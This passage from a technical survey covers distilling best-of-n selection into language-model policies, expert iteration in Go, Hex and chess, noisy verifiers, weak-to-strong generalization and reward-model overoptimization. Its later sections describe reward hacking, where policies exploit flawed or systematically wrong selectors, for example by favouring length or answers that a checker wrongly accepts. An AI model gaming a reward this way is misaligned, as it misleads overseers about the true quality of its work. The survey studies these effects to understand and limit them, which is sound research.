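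Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Moving the anchor a little at every step gave the same reward as moving it every 50 steps, with much less drift from the base policy. On the 7-billion-parameter model, J-BOND reached a better trade-off between reward and drift than ordinary reinforcement learning at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, the largest of which has 9 billion parameters. The paper reports rewards, drift and benchmark comparisons for the Gemma models but not their distance from best-of-n, so the evidence on how closely a trained model matches best-of-n comes from the smaller T5 model.

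### Why a high score is not fidelity

Earlier research on distilling one network into another drew the same distinction. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues measured how often a student image classifier agreed with its teacher, separately from how often the student was right. Students often differed considerably from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them exactly, and the researchers attributed much of the difference to the difficulty of optimization. Closer agreement did not always make a student more accurate. A student with the same architecture as its teacher can surpass the teacher only by disagreeing with it.

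Best-of-n separates the two even more sharply, since a policy can beat it on win rate by never giving its weaker outputs. The most direct test of fidelity is the divergence from the selected distribution, in both directions. For best-of-n with continuous scores, a developer can estimate the forward KL by averaging

$$\log n + (n-1)\log Q(x,y) + \log \pi_0(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

over fresh best-of-n samples, and the reverse KL by averaging the negative of this expression over the policy's own outputs.

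Papers more often compare win rates at equal distance from the base policy, perhaps because this needs no estimate of the target. The comparison can reveal a bad copy, such as a policy that has moved as far as best-of-8 but wins only 75% of the time, because some of its movement doesn't reflect the selector's preferences. But different policies can share both numbers, so matching them isn't enough to confirm that a policy is a good copy. The distance is also hard to estimate for long texts. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that their KL estimates did not reflect, so they measured length separately.

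Lowering the temperature concentrates a policy on its most probable outputs, which can raise its score without making it more like best-of-n. A fair comparison samples the trained policy at the temperature used to generate the candidates from the base policy. Testing at several temperatures, as Amini and colleagues did, also helps assess the less probable outputs. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive on summaries at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but at higher temperatures their average rewards fell close to or below the base policy's because many of their less probable summaries were not good.

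Researchers usually use a second reward model to detect reward hacking, but it also tests how closely a trained policy copies best-of-n. An exact copy would match best-of-n on every measure, including length, tone and the scores of reward models not used in the selection. Best-of-100 scored higher than variational best-of-n under the 6.9-billion-parameter evaluator, which is evidence that variational best-of-n had not reproduced it, regardless of which summaries people would prefer.

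### Larger models and training that keeps the selector

The published measurements of how closely distilled models match best-of-n come from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. A larger policy should represent a different target for each prompt more easily, which would reduce the error from limited capacity but not the errors from estimated quantiles or one-sided losses. In December 2026, Dai and Du still use BOND as their example of best-of-n distillation. They point out that one round of distillation can make a policy at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the original policy.

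Another line of work avoids the copying problem by leaving the selector in place. *Inference-aware fine-tuning* trains a policy so that the answer chosen from its $n$ attempts is good, whatever the quality of the others. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* derives the training rule for problems with a right or wrong answer. If $p$ is the probability that one attempt fails, correct answers receive the weight

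$$\frac{n\,p^{\,n-1}}{1-p^{\,n}}.$$

At $n = 32$, the weight is about 85 for a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, 1.3 for one it solves 10% of the time, and nearly zero for one it solves half the time. Best-of-32 already solves the last problem almost always, so further training on it would gain almost nothing. Rejection sampling fine-tuning favors easier problems instead, because a problem's share of the training data grows with its pass rate.

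With Gemma 2B, these methods raised the accuracy of best-of-32 on the MATH benchmark from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 attempts rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. The learned verifier evidently limited accuracy on MATH a great deal, since it picked a correct answer for fewer than half of the problems that had one. The reinforcement learning version can account for the verifier's errors because its reward depends on whether the chosen answer is actually correct, not on the verifier's score.

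*InfAlign* (2024) reaches a similar goal by changing the reward. It shows that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can produce the best policy for a given selection procedure if the developer first transforms the scores suitably. The method improved the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence by 3–8% over existing methods for best-of-n and for worst-of-n, which models an attacker who keeps trying until the model gives a harmful answer. Its advantage was slight without any selection at the time of use.

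In theory, too, a selector can be more useful for choosing outputs than for training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can be worse than a less accurate one for policy-gradient training. This can happen when the differences between its scores are too small. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but scores the best only 0.001 above the worst, best-of-n works perfectly with it, but regularized reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ would make the best answer only about 1% more likely relative to the worst. BOND and variational best-of-n avoid this failure by converting scores into ranks before training.

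Inference-aware training loses distillation's main saving in compute and makes the selector harder to remove later. The trained policy mixes its best responses with more varied ones, so a user who received a single unselected response would sometimes get one of the varied ones.

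## Expert iteration in games and language models

One round of best-of-n distillation produces a policy at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the original policy. Expert iteration gets past this limit by building a new selector on each new policy. How fast it improves the policy depends on how much better each selector is than the current policy and how closely the next policy matches that selector. A policy that performs as well as the selector it was trained on can still be much worse than a selector that uses the policy's own network.

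### Tree search as a selector built on the policy

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that learned without human games. DeepMind (2017) described it as its own teacher, because each updated network goes back into the search that produces the next round of training moves. Every search consists of many simulations from the current position. At the first move, and in full tree search at later moves too, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

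$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

in the form that *Policy Gradient Search* gives. $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favors moves that the policy considers likely and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to a move accumulate. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and the search adds this estimate to the averages along the path.

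The selected distribution is the share of search visits that each move receives. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network to match these shares by minimizing forward KL, and also to predict the winner. The search therefore takes both its suggestions and its evaluations from the network it will later be used to train. It adds the rules of the game and several moves of lookahead.

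### How much of the search a network absorbs

In their first experiment on Hex, Anthony and colleagues used a fixed teacher, a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. A network trained on 100,000 of the search's moves still failed to predict the chosen move in about 47% of positions. Further training on 300,000 positions from the network's own games raised its strength by 120 Elo. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.) The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search, so the two were roughly equal in strength.

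One version of the network learned to predict only the move the search chose, while another learned to predict the share of search visits each move received. Their prediction errors differed by less than one percentage point, but the second version was about 50 Elo stronger. Its loss penalized confusing two similarly good moves less than confusing a good move with a bad one.

Distillation worked less well in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million games, producing 15.3 billion scores. They trained transformers to predict these scores, then had them play the move with the highest predicted score. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached 2299 Elo in a tournament where the Stockfish version that had labeled the data reached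 2711. With a gap of 412 points, the transformer would be expected to score about 9% of the available points against that version. It still reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans.

Increasing the model from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, and doubling it from there added another 40. At a fixed parameter count, extra layers stopped helping at around 16. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scaling would close the gap or a different architecture is needed.

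Part of the shortfall came from the labels. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and the researchers converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning. A checkmate in three moves and one in five therefore got the same label, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. For play on the chess site Lichess, they fixed this by consulting Stockfish in such positions. In tests with a smaller model, the network solved 83.3% of chess puzzles when it learned scores for all moves and 65.7% when it learned only the best move. Most of that difference probably came from the larger number of training examples in the first case.

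In self-play programs, the comparison is between a network and a search that uses the same network. *Policy Gradient Search* measured the gap between them for Hex at several stages of training. Ruoss and colleagues measured it for two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated it for the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

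| Network | Search | Elo gained from search |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 board, early in training | 800 simulations | 481 |
| Hex, 9×9 board, halfway | 800 simulations | 244 |
| Hex, 9×9 board, end of training | 800 simulations | 171 |
| Hex, 13×13 board, end of training | 800 simulations | 269 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 566 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 693 |
| KataGo | 512 simulations | 1,762 |
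| AlphaGo Zero | 5 seconds per move | 2,130 |

Rating scales differ between games, so their ratings can be compared only roughly. AlphaGo Zero's raw network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that defeated the European champion in 2015. With search, it reached 5,185. The gap between AlphaGo Zero's two ratings overstates the copying error, because the rated program searched for five seconds per move, while the searches that produced training moves in the first AlphaGo Zero run took about 0.4 seconds. The network was therefore probably never trained to match the longer searches.

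Playing strength also measures fidelity only indirectly. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, compared KataGo's raw policy directly with the result of a long search. In four games, the policy's top move matched the search's in 53% to 64% of positions, depending on the game and the network. Over 915 positions from strong amateur games, a later and larger network had a smaller average KL divergence from the search than an early one, but its largest divergences were more extreme. Many of the disagreements may be harmless, because a Go position often has several good moves.

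### Why the gap reopens

After the Hex network matched its teacher, Anthony and colleagues used it to guide the same kind of search. The guided search won 97% of games against the original search, a lead of about 600 Elo, although consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations without the network gave a win rate of only 56%, or about 42 Elo. At that rate, the original search would need more than 14 doublings to gain the same amount.

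As a simple model of repeated rounds, suppose that search adds 600 Elo to any policy it uses, and that each new policy recovers 80% of this lead. The policy then gains 480 Elo per round. After five rounds it has gained 2,400 Elo and is stronger than the first four experts that taught it. It is still 120 Elo behind the fifth and 600 behind a search that uses its own network, and the 600 gap would remain even if copying were perfect.

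KataGo comes close to this model. Wang and colleagues found that its strength rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of simulations, and that the curves for weaker and stronger networks have similar shapes, with the stronger network's curve higher. Training therefore improves the network and the search together. Eight simulations per move add about 325 Elo and 512 add about 1,762, so each of the six doublings from 8 to 512 adds about 240 on average.

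One of their matches shows how slowly a network can catch up even with an old expert. The latest KataGo network, without search, played a much earlier one that searched 1,600 positions per move. The earlier network was comparable to the strongest in the original KataGo paper. The latest network had received over 15,000 GPU-days of training and played at the level of a weak professional, but it won only 27 of 3,200 games.

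In Hex, the gain from search shrank during training. The Elo gaps in the table imply that search beat the raw network in about 94% of games early on and 73% at the end. Some of this decline may come from the test, which started games from every legal opening move. Many openings give one side a large advantage, so stronger players would more often split each pair of games. Search also adds less as a network approaches perfect play, which is more realistic on a 9×9 Hex board than in Go.

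Small differences between experts also accumulate. In *Policy Gradient Search*, full tree search was about 85 Elo stronger on average than a simpler search that does not adapt its simulations. When each was used as the expert throughout training, the resulting raw networks differed clearly in strength.

### Expert iteration against reinforcement learning in language models

For language models, the expert is usually the current policy plus a filter rather than a tree search, so its advantage over the policy comes from variation among the policy's own answers. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared this form of expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K, using Llama 2 models they had first fine-tuned on worked solutions. In each round, they drew 96 answers per question, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and trained again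 from the pretrained model. The table shows accuracy with a single answer, with the best of 96 answers chosen by a separate reward model, and with credit for any correct answer among 96.

| Model and training | Single answer | Reward model's choice | Any of 96 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, worked solutions only | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| 7B, expert iteration | 48% | 64% | 80% |
| 7B, PPO with answer check | 44% | 58% | 77% |
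| 7B, PPO with reward model | 46% | 59% | 79% |
| 13B, worked solutions only | 48% | 68% | 84% |
| 13B, expert iteration | 53% | 71% | 88% |
| 13B, PPO with answer check | 51% | 67% | 85% |

Expert iteration did best and needed about as many samples as PPO. Havrilla and colleagues suggest two reasons why PPO had no advantage. Writing a solution involves no outside randomness, and imitating successful attempts is known to work well in such settings. PPO also explored little beyond the solutions the starting model could already produce.

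The same results show a gap in language models similar to the one between a raw network and its search. After expert iteration had leveled off, the 7B model's single answers were correct 48% of the time, below the 54% that the starting model reached when the reward model chose among its answers. The benefit of selection grew from 13 to 16 points for the 7B model and shrank from 20 to 18 for the 13B model. Selection therefore remained about as useful as before, but these figures do not measure copying error, because the training filter was an answer check and not this reward model.

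Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Echo Chamber*. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so that they knew all the training data, and then compared expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K. Expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO. One 150-million-parameter model reached almost 60% with PPO and less than 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

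Zhao and colleagues suspect that expert iteration fell behind because every round restarted from the original base model, while PPO kept updating the improved model. Restarting cannot be the whole explanation, since Havrilla and colleagues also restarted and found that doing so was crucial for the best results. But their restarted model trained on accepted solutions from all earlier rounds, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe building each training set from the latest model's samples. Zhao and colleagues also stopped after two or three rounds, while the Llama models needed four when they started without worked solutions.

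The base models differed too. Those in *Echo Chamber* had learned several solution formats, some in code and some in ordinary language, and PPO usually settled on one within the first pass over the questions. Expert iteration shifted the mix only slightly, as would a policy that faithfully copied an answer check. If two formats are equally common and are correct 40% and 20% of the time, one round of selection changes their shares to 67% and 33%. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from going beyond the selector's preferences. But this does not explain the 15-point difference, because the model that showed it was pretrained on only one of the instruction formats.

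Frequent updates probably matter too, as the near-tie between RAFT++ and GRPO suggested. *Echo Chamber*'s rounds were much longer than RAFT++'s iterations, so most of the training in each round used samples from an outdated policy.

Later work does not settle the ranking. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) used four rounds of preference training on individual reasoning steps, with about 3,000 prompts per round, and found GRPO less efficient on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The preference training learns from worse steps as well as better ones, so it is related to expert iteration but not an instance of it.

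*LeAct* (2026) suggests that the content of the training texts can matter more than the number of rounds. It trains a language model to imitate an expert's actions in games such as variants of Leduc poker. Given the expert's action, the model writes reasoning that could lead to it, and the method scores that reasoning by how well it predicts the action. One round of this did better than expert iteration with ordinary reasoning in every game tested. The model's own reasoning also worked better than reasoning written by an expert, probably because it was closer to how the model reasons without being given the answer.

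### A rare method over three rounds

Repeated rounds of selection and training can remove good answers that the selector always accepts. Suppose a policy solves a problem by a common method in 38% of attempts, by a rare but correct method in 2%, and is wrong in the other 60%. If the next policy copied the accepted answers exactly, it would use the rare method 5% of the time, and further rounds would change nothing because every answer would already pass.

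Now suppose copying is imperfect. Each round removes only half of the wrong answers, and training halves the odds of the rare method relative to the common one.

| Round | Correct answers | Rare method | Rare method appears in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 2.0% | 73% |
| 1 | 70% | 1.8% | 69% |
| 2 | 85% | 1.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 0.6% | 32% |

Accuracy rises in every round while the rare method disappears, because an accept-or-reject selector offsets less of the loss from copying as the policy improves. In the first round, only 40% of answers pass, so selection multiplies the rare method's frequency by 2.5, which nearly makes up for that loss. By the third round, 85% pass and selection multiplies it by only 1.18.

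Real training also uses a limited number of samples. With 16 attempts in the first round, there is a 72% chance that the rare method does not appear. In that case, the next policy can retain the method only through training on other problems or from pretraining.

A selector that prefers the rare method protects it more. If best-of-4 ranks it above everything else, three rounds of exact copying raise its frequency from 2% to 7.8%, 27.6% and 72.6%. If each copy reproduces half of the selected frequency, the method reaches 13% after three rounds. But if each copy reproduces only a fifth, its frequency falls to just under 1%, because best-of-4 can at most quadruple a rare answer's probability.

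Restarting from the base model discards the weights damaged in the last round, but this kind of error persists because the training samples still come from the damaged policy. Mixing in accepted samples from earlier rounds helps more directly, as it did after Llama 2 lost its ability to rhyme.

### Success over many attempts

Researchers usually measure lost diversity by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on automatically checked rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when $k$ was small, but fewer when $k$ was large. Further analysis found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. Distillation from a different teacher model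 could add new patterns of reasoning.

Exact selection would add no new reasoning either. But the decline at large $k$, like the one Zhu and colleagues found on MATH, suggests that training also lost some of the answers the selector accepts.

This decline does not always occur. In experiments by Havrilla and colleagues, expert iteration raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 96 attempts, from 72% to 80% for the smaller model. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of human solutions tends to lower this share as training continues, and they attribute the difference to the more varied solutions a model generates itself. Zhao and colleagues saw pass@64 fall slightly late in PPO training on GSM8K, but a stronger KL penalty kept it stable with similar single-attempt accuracy. Pass@64 improved on harder contest problems that were not part of that training.

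*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum orders tasks so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones. In principle, an answer that was too rare to be sampled at the start can then become likely enough to sample. The base model would still have given that answer a nonzero probability, so how far training goes "beyond" the base depends on how many attempts the comparison allows.

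Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of reaching the right answer through a guess or faulty reasoning, the problem counts as solved in 72% of tests with 256 attempts. Some of the base models' advantage at large $k$ may come from such successes, particularly where the checker tests only a short final answer.

### Where repeated best-of-n ends

Repeating best-of-n leads to a different endpoint from repeatedly accepting every correct answer. *Faster WIND* proves that endlessly repeating exact best-of-n leads to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The players are two policies, each trying to maximize the average logarithm of the probability that its output scores at least as high as the other's. The proof assumes that the original policy gives every possible output a nonzero probability.

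At this equilibrium, the policy produces only the outputs that the selector scores highest. If a single answer has the top score, the policy always gives it, even if the second-best answer is almost as good. Selection then adds nothing, because all $n$ candidates have the same score. The gap has closed only because the policy has lost all variety except among tied answers. Its outputs don't show how the selector ranks lower-scoring answers.

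Mixing the original policy back in at every round leads to a milder endpoint. If $\beta$ is the strength of the pull toward the original policy $\pi_0$, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,F_\pi(y)^{1/\beta},$$

where $F_\pi(y)$ is the probability that an output of the equilibrium policy scores no higher than $y$. In the continuous case, and for $\beta$ above 1, the solution is best-of-$m$ on the original policy with

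$$m = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, repeating the process indefinitely converges to best-of-2, and with $\beta = 4/3$ it converges to best-of-4. At $\beta = 1$ or below, the pull is too weak to keep $m$ from growing without limit. A developer can therefore choose an endpoint that preserves variety, but that policy will gain as much win rate from further selection as any other.

Like the sequence of targets in repeated BOND, these endpoints hold only if every copy is exact.

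### Would enough rounds close the gap?

The claim that they would is most plausible when the target stays fixed. The Hex network eventually matched a plain search in strength, and *LeAct* stops training at the first round in which the policy matches the expert's distribution. For a selector that improves with the policy, the claim holds only if selection eventually stops improving on the policy. In both cases, the claim also depends on three assumptions.

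The policy must be able to represent the target. The chess results are evidence that networks of up to 270 million parameters cannot, and KataGo's raw network still loses to an old search after extensive training. A network does a fixed amount of computation per move, while a search can continue for as long as its operator allows. A language model can narrow this difference by reasoning at length before it answers, but this uses some of the computation that distillation was meant to save.

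Good samples must also keep appearing, and game programs can force this. The Hex search tries every legal first move at least once, and AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the policy's first-move probabilities so that the search may try any move. Self-play keeps supplying new positions. A language model cannot try every possible solution, and in the experiments by Havrilla and colleagues it faced the same training questions in every round. Its accuracy leveled off after two rounds, and the share of problems for which it produced at least one correct answer stopped rising early in reinforcement learning. More attempts, noise or a curriculum can delay this plateau.

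Finally, the selector must stay reliable as the policy changes. The rules of Go always identify the winner of a finished game, but until the game ends, the search relies on learned estimates. Wang and colleagues found a weakness in KataGo that persists despite self-play training and very long searches. Language models more often depend on reward models and answer checks that make mistakes. If best-of-n selection is repeated indefinitely and nothing keeps the policy close to the original, a single bad answer that the selector wrongly scores highest becomes the policy's only answer to that prompt.

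## What happens to the selector's errors

Some policies trained on a flawed selector's choices become more accurate than the selector, while others repeat its mistakes far more often than the base policy made them. The outcome depends mostly on whether the selector's errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one wrong answer, B, 48% of the time, and gives another, C, 12% of the time. The selector accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, it is equally likely to accept B and C. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 32 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so about 73% of the accepted answers are right. Before training, the policy's most likely answer was B. After training to match the accepted answers exactly, its most likely answer is the right one.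 If it always gave that answer, it would make no mistakes on this question, even though the selector misjudges one answer in five.

Now suppose the selector always accepts C and always rejects B. Its error rates are unchanged, because C makes up a fifth of the wrong answers. The first round again gives 73% right answers, but every remaining wrong answer is C, which the selector accepts more often than the right answer. The table shows the results for both selectors over repeated rounds of exact copying.

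| Rounds | Right, random errors | Accepted, random errors | Right, systematic error | Accepted, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 44% | 40% | 44% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 68% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 63% | 87% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 80% | 47% | 91% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 80% | 26% | 95% |

With the systematic error, the acceptance rate rises while accuracy falls. A developer who tested only the policy's most likely answer would find it correct every time through round five and wrong every time from round six on.

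*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same process for GRPO. The direction of learning depends on Youden's index $J$, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Wrong answers disappear if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. For both selectors in the example, $J$ starts at $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Random errors keep it there, but the systematic error lowers it to $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ after one round, because the only wrong answer left is C, which the selector always accepts. If that selector also accepted every right answer, $J$ would fall to zero after the first round, and accuracy would stay at 77% with further training.

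Whether a selector's errors act like random errors depends partly on the policy. A unit test gives the same verdict on the same program every time, so its errors aren't random, but they still act like random errors if the policy can't learn what the wrongly accepted programs have in common. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a fixed pattern of wrongly accepted answers that was practically impossible to exploit only slowed training.

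### How much random error training can absorb

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by adding noise to the test results of Python programs while training Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In their model, as long as $J$ is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not its end point. Rejecting right answers slows the last stage most. The share of wrong answers then shrinks as $1/t$ over training time $t$, compared with $1/t^2$ for a selector that accepts every right answer.

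Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. With correct test results, the average test score late in training was 0.890. They then gave each group of attempts at a problem a set probability, the noise rate, of having all its test results inverted. The score stayed within one point of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, fell by two points at 30%, and fell much further at 40%. These estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% noise that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

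Inverting a whole group is a mild form of noise. It reverses the update from that group, so at a 30% rate the average update still points in the right direction, at 40% of its usual strength. Errors in single attempts or single tests lowered scores more. At a 10% rate, the best scores were 0.864 and 0.854 respectively, compared with 0.891 for inverted groups and 0.900 without noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so no faulty program passed consistently. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

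Random errors can also leave a policy worse than it was before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control rules by naming the features that determined them. A program can compute the true quality of each explanation exactly. Quality started at 0.731 and rose to an average of 0.871 when this exact score was the reward. It reached only 0.821 with a selector that misread each feature 5% of the time. With a 15% misreading rate, it fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. Small error rates on single items can add up to a high error rate for a whole output. Here there are ten features, so misreading each one 15% of the time distorts the judgment of about 80% of explanations.

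### When the policy surpasses its supervisor

In the 40% example, training improved accuracy because the selector's information was right on average. A policy can also surpass its supervisor because training brings out an ability it already had. Scores would rise in either case, but only in the first would the improvement come from the selector's information.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by much smaller ones. The small model supplied answers instead of choosing among the student's, but its mistakes entered the training data in the same way. Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

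$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80% for a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Students did much worse on reward modelling, the task closest to building a selector, where they usually recovered only about 10%.

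Much of this improvement seems to come from the student's existing abilities. On many of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the knowledge was already easy to reach. Burns and colleagues also note that their models had been trained on a lot of human text showing good performance on such tasks. A model may not have comparable examples for a task that no human can do.

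Closer imitation of the supervisor made the students worse. With unlimited data, a student that matched the supervisor's labels perfectly would recover none of the gap. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory, showing that in a regression setting and under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

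*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to correcting the supervisor's wrong labels and to covering cases that the labels left out. Only the second extends the supervisor's judgment to new cases.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give an example of correction from chess in *Transcendence*. They trained a transformer on transcripts of games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. It had learned chess only from these games, so there was no earlier ability to bring out. They prove that sampling at a low temperature can produce this effect. If players make different mistakes but often agree on the good move, a low temperature makes the mistakes rarer. In the 40% example with random errors, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 after the first round would raise accuracy from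 73% to 91%. But if most players make the same mistake in some position, a low temperature makes that mistake nearly certain.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect skill denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalization. They train models on text from simulated experts who each know different things, and find that several kinds of diversity in the data help the models surpass the experts. Diversity helps denoising because mistakes cancel only if the experts don't share them.

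Sometimes a supervisor is reliable on easy problems but not on hard ones. Burns and colleagues use the term easy-to-hard generalization for the hope that training on the easy problems will be enough. In *Echo Chamber*, models trained with PPO on school word problems also improved on contest problems, which is some evidence for it. But the models may just have used one good solution format more consistently, without the standard of correctness carrying over to the harder problems.

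*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest reason to credit the base policy. It found that Qwen models could improve at mathematics even from incorrect rewards, as Plesner and colleagues recount. Rewards that carry no information about correctness cannot teach a model which answers are right, so the gains came largely from abilities the base policy already had. Zhu and Kang (2026) replied that noise does hurt. In their experiments, which Egashira and colleagues describe, performance collapsed when the checker used random answers in place of the correct ones. When it used wrong answers from another language model, the gains were smaller but did not disappear.

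An improvement after training on selected samples is therefore weak evidence that the selector judged well. A control run with uninformative verdicts would show how much of the improvement the base policy could produce without the selector's judgments.

### Overoptimization

Reward models give scores instead of verdicts, and their flaws matter more the harder a policy pursues high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a 6-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgment. They called its score the gold reward. Its choices between pairs of responses served as training data for smaller reward models, which then acted as selectors. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gold reward followed

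$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants differ between the two methods. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the selector's flaws reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the selector's own score keeps rising. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

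Reinforcement learning moves much farther from the base policy than best-of-n for the same gain, so distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look more alike when compared at the same selector score. On that comparison, reinforcement learning has less gold reward than best-of-n at first, but its gold reward peaks at a higher level.

Ordinary random error does not explain the fall in true quality. If a selector's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the score is real, no matter how high the score goes. For true quality to fall, the noise must occasionally be enormous or the error must be systematic. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reward models failing on outputs unlike their training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better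 and keep favouring length after it stops helping.

The same thing happens when a developer uses best-of-n without training. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item most. They prove that, under common conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so once it has peaked and begun to fall, drawing more candidates will not bring it back up. Their method for finding the best $n$ needs examples with known true rewards, so the selector's scores alone are not enough to find it.

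More preference data raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained selectors on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. They also derive bounds on how far a policy can usefully move from its base. By those bounds, ten times as much data justifies roughly 1.2 to 2.3 more nats of divergence, which for best-of-n means about three to ten times as many candidates.

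The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their base model, relied more on simple features such as length. A small or tightly constrained policy may therefore learn a selector's crude preferences before its finer distinctions.

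### Training against flawed verifiers

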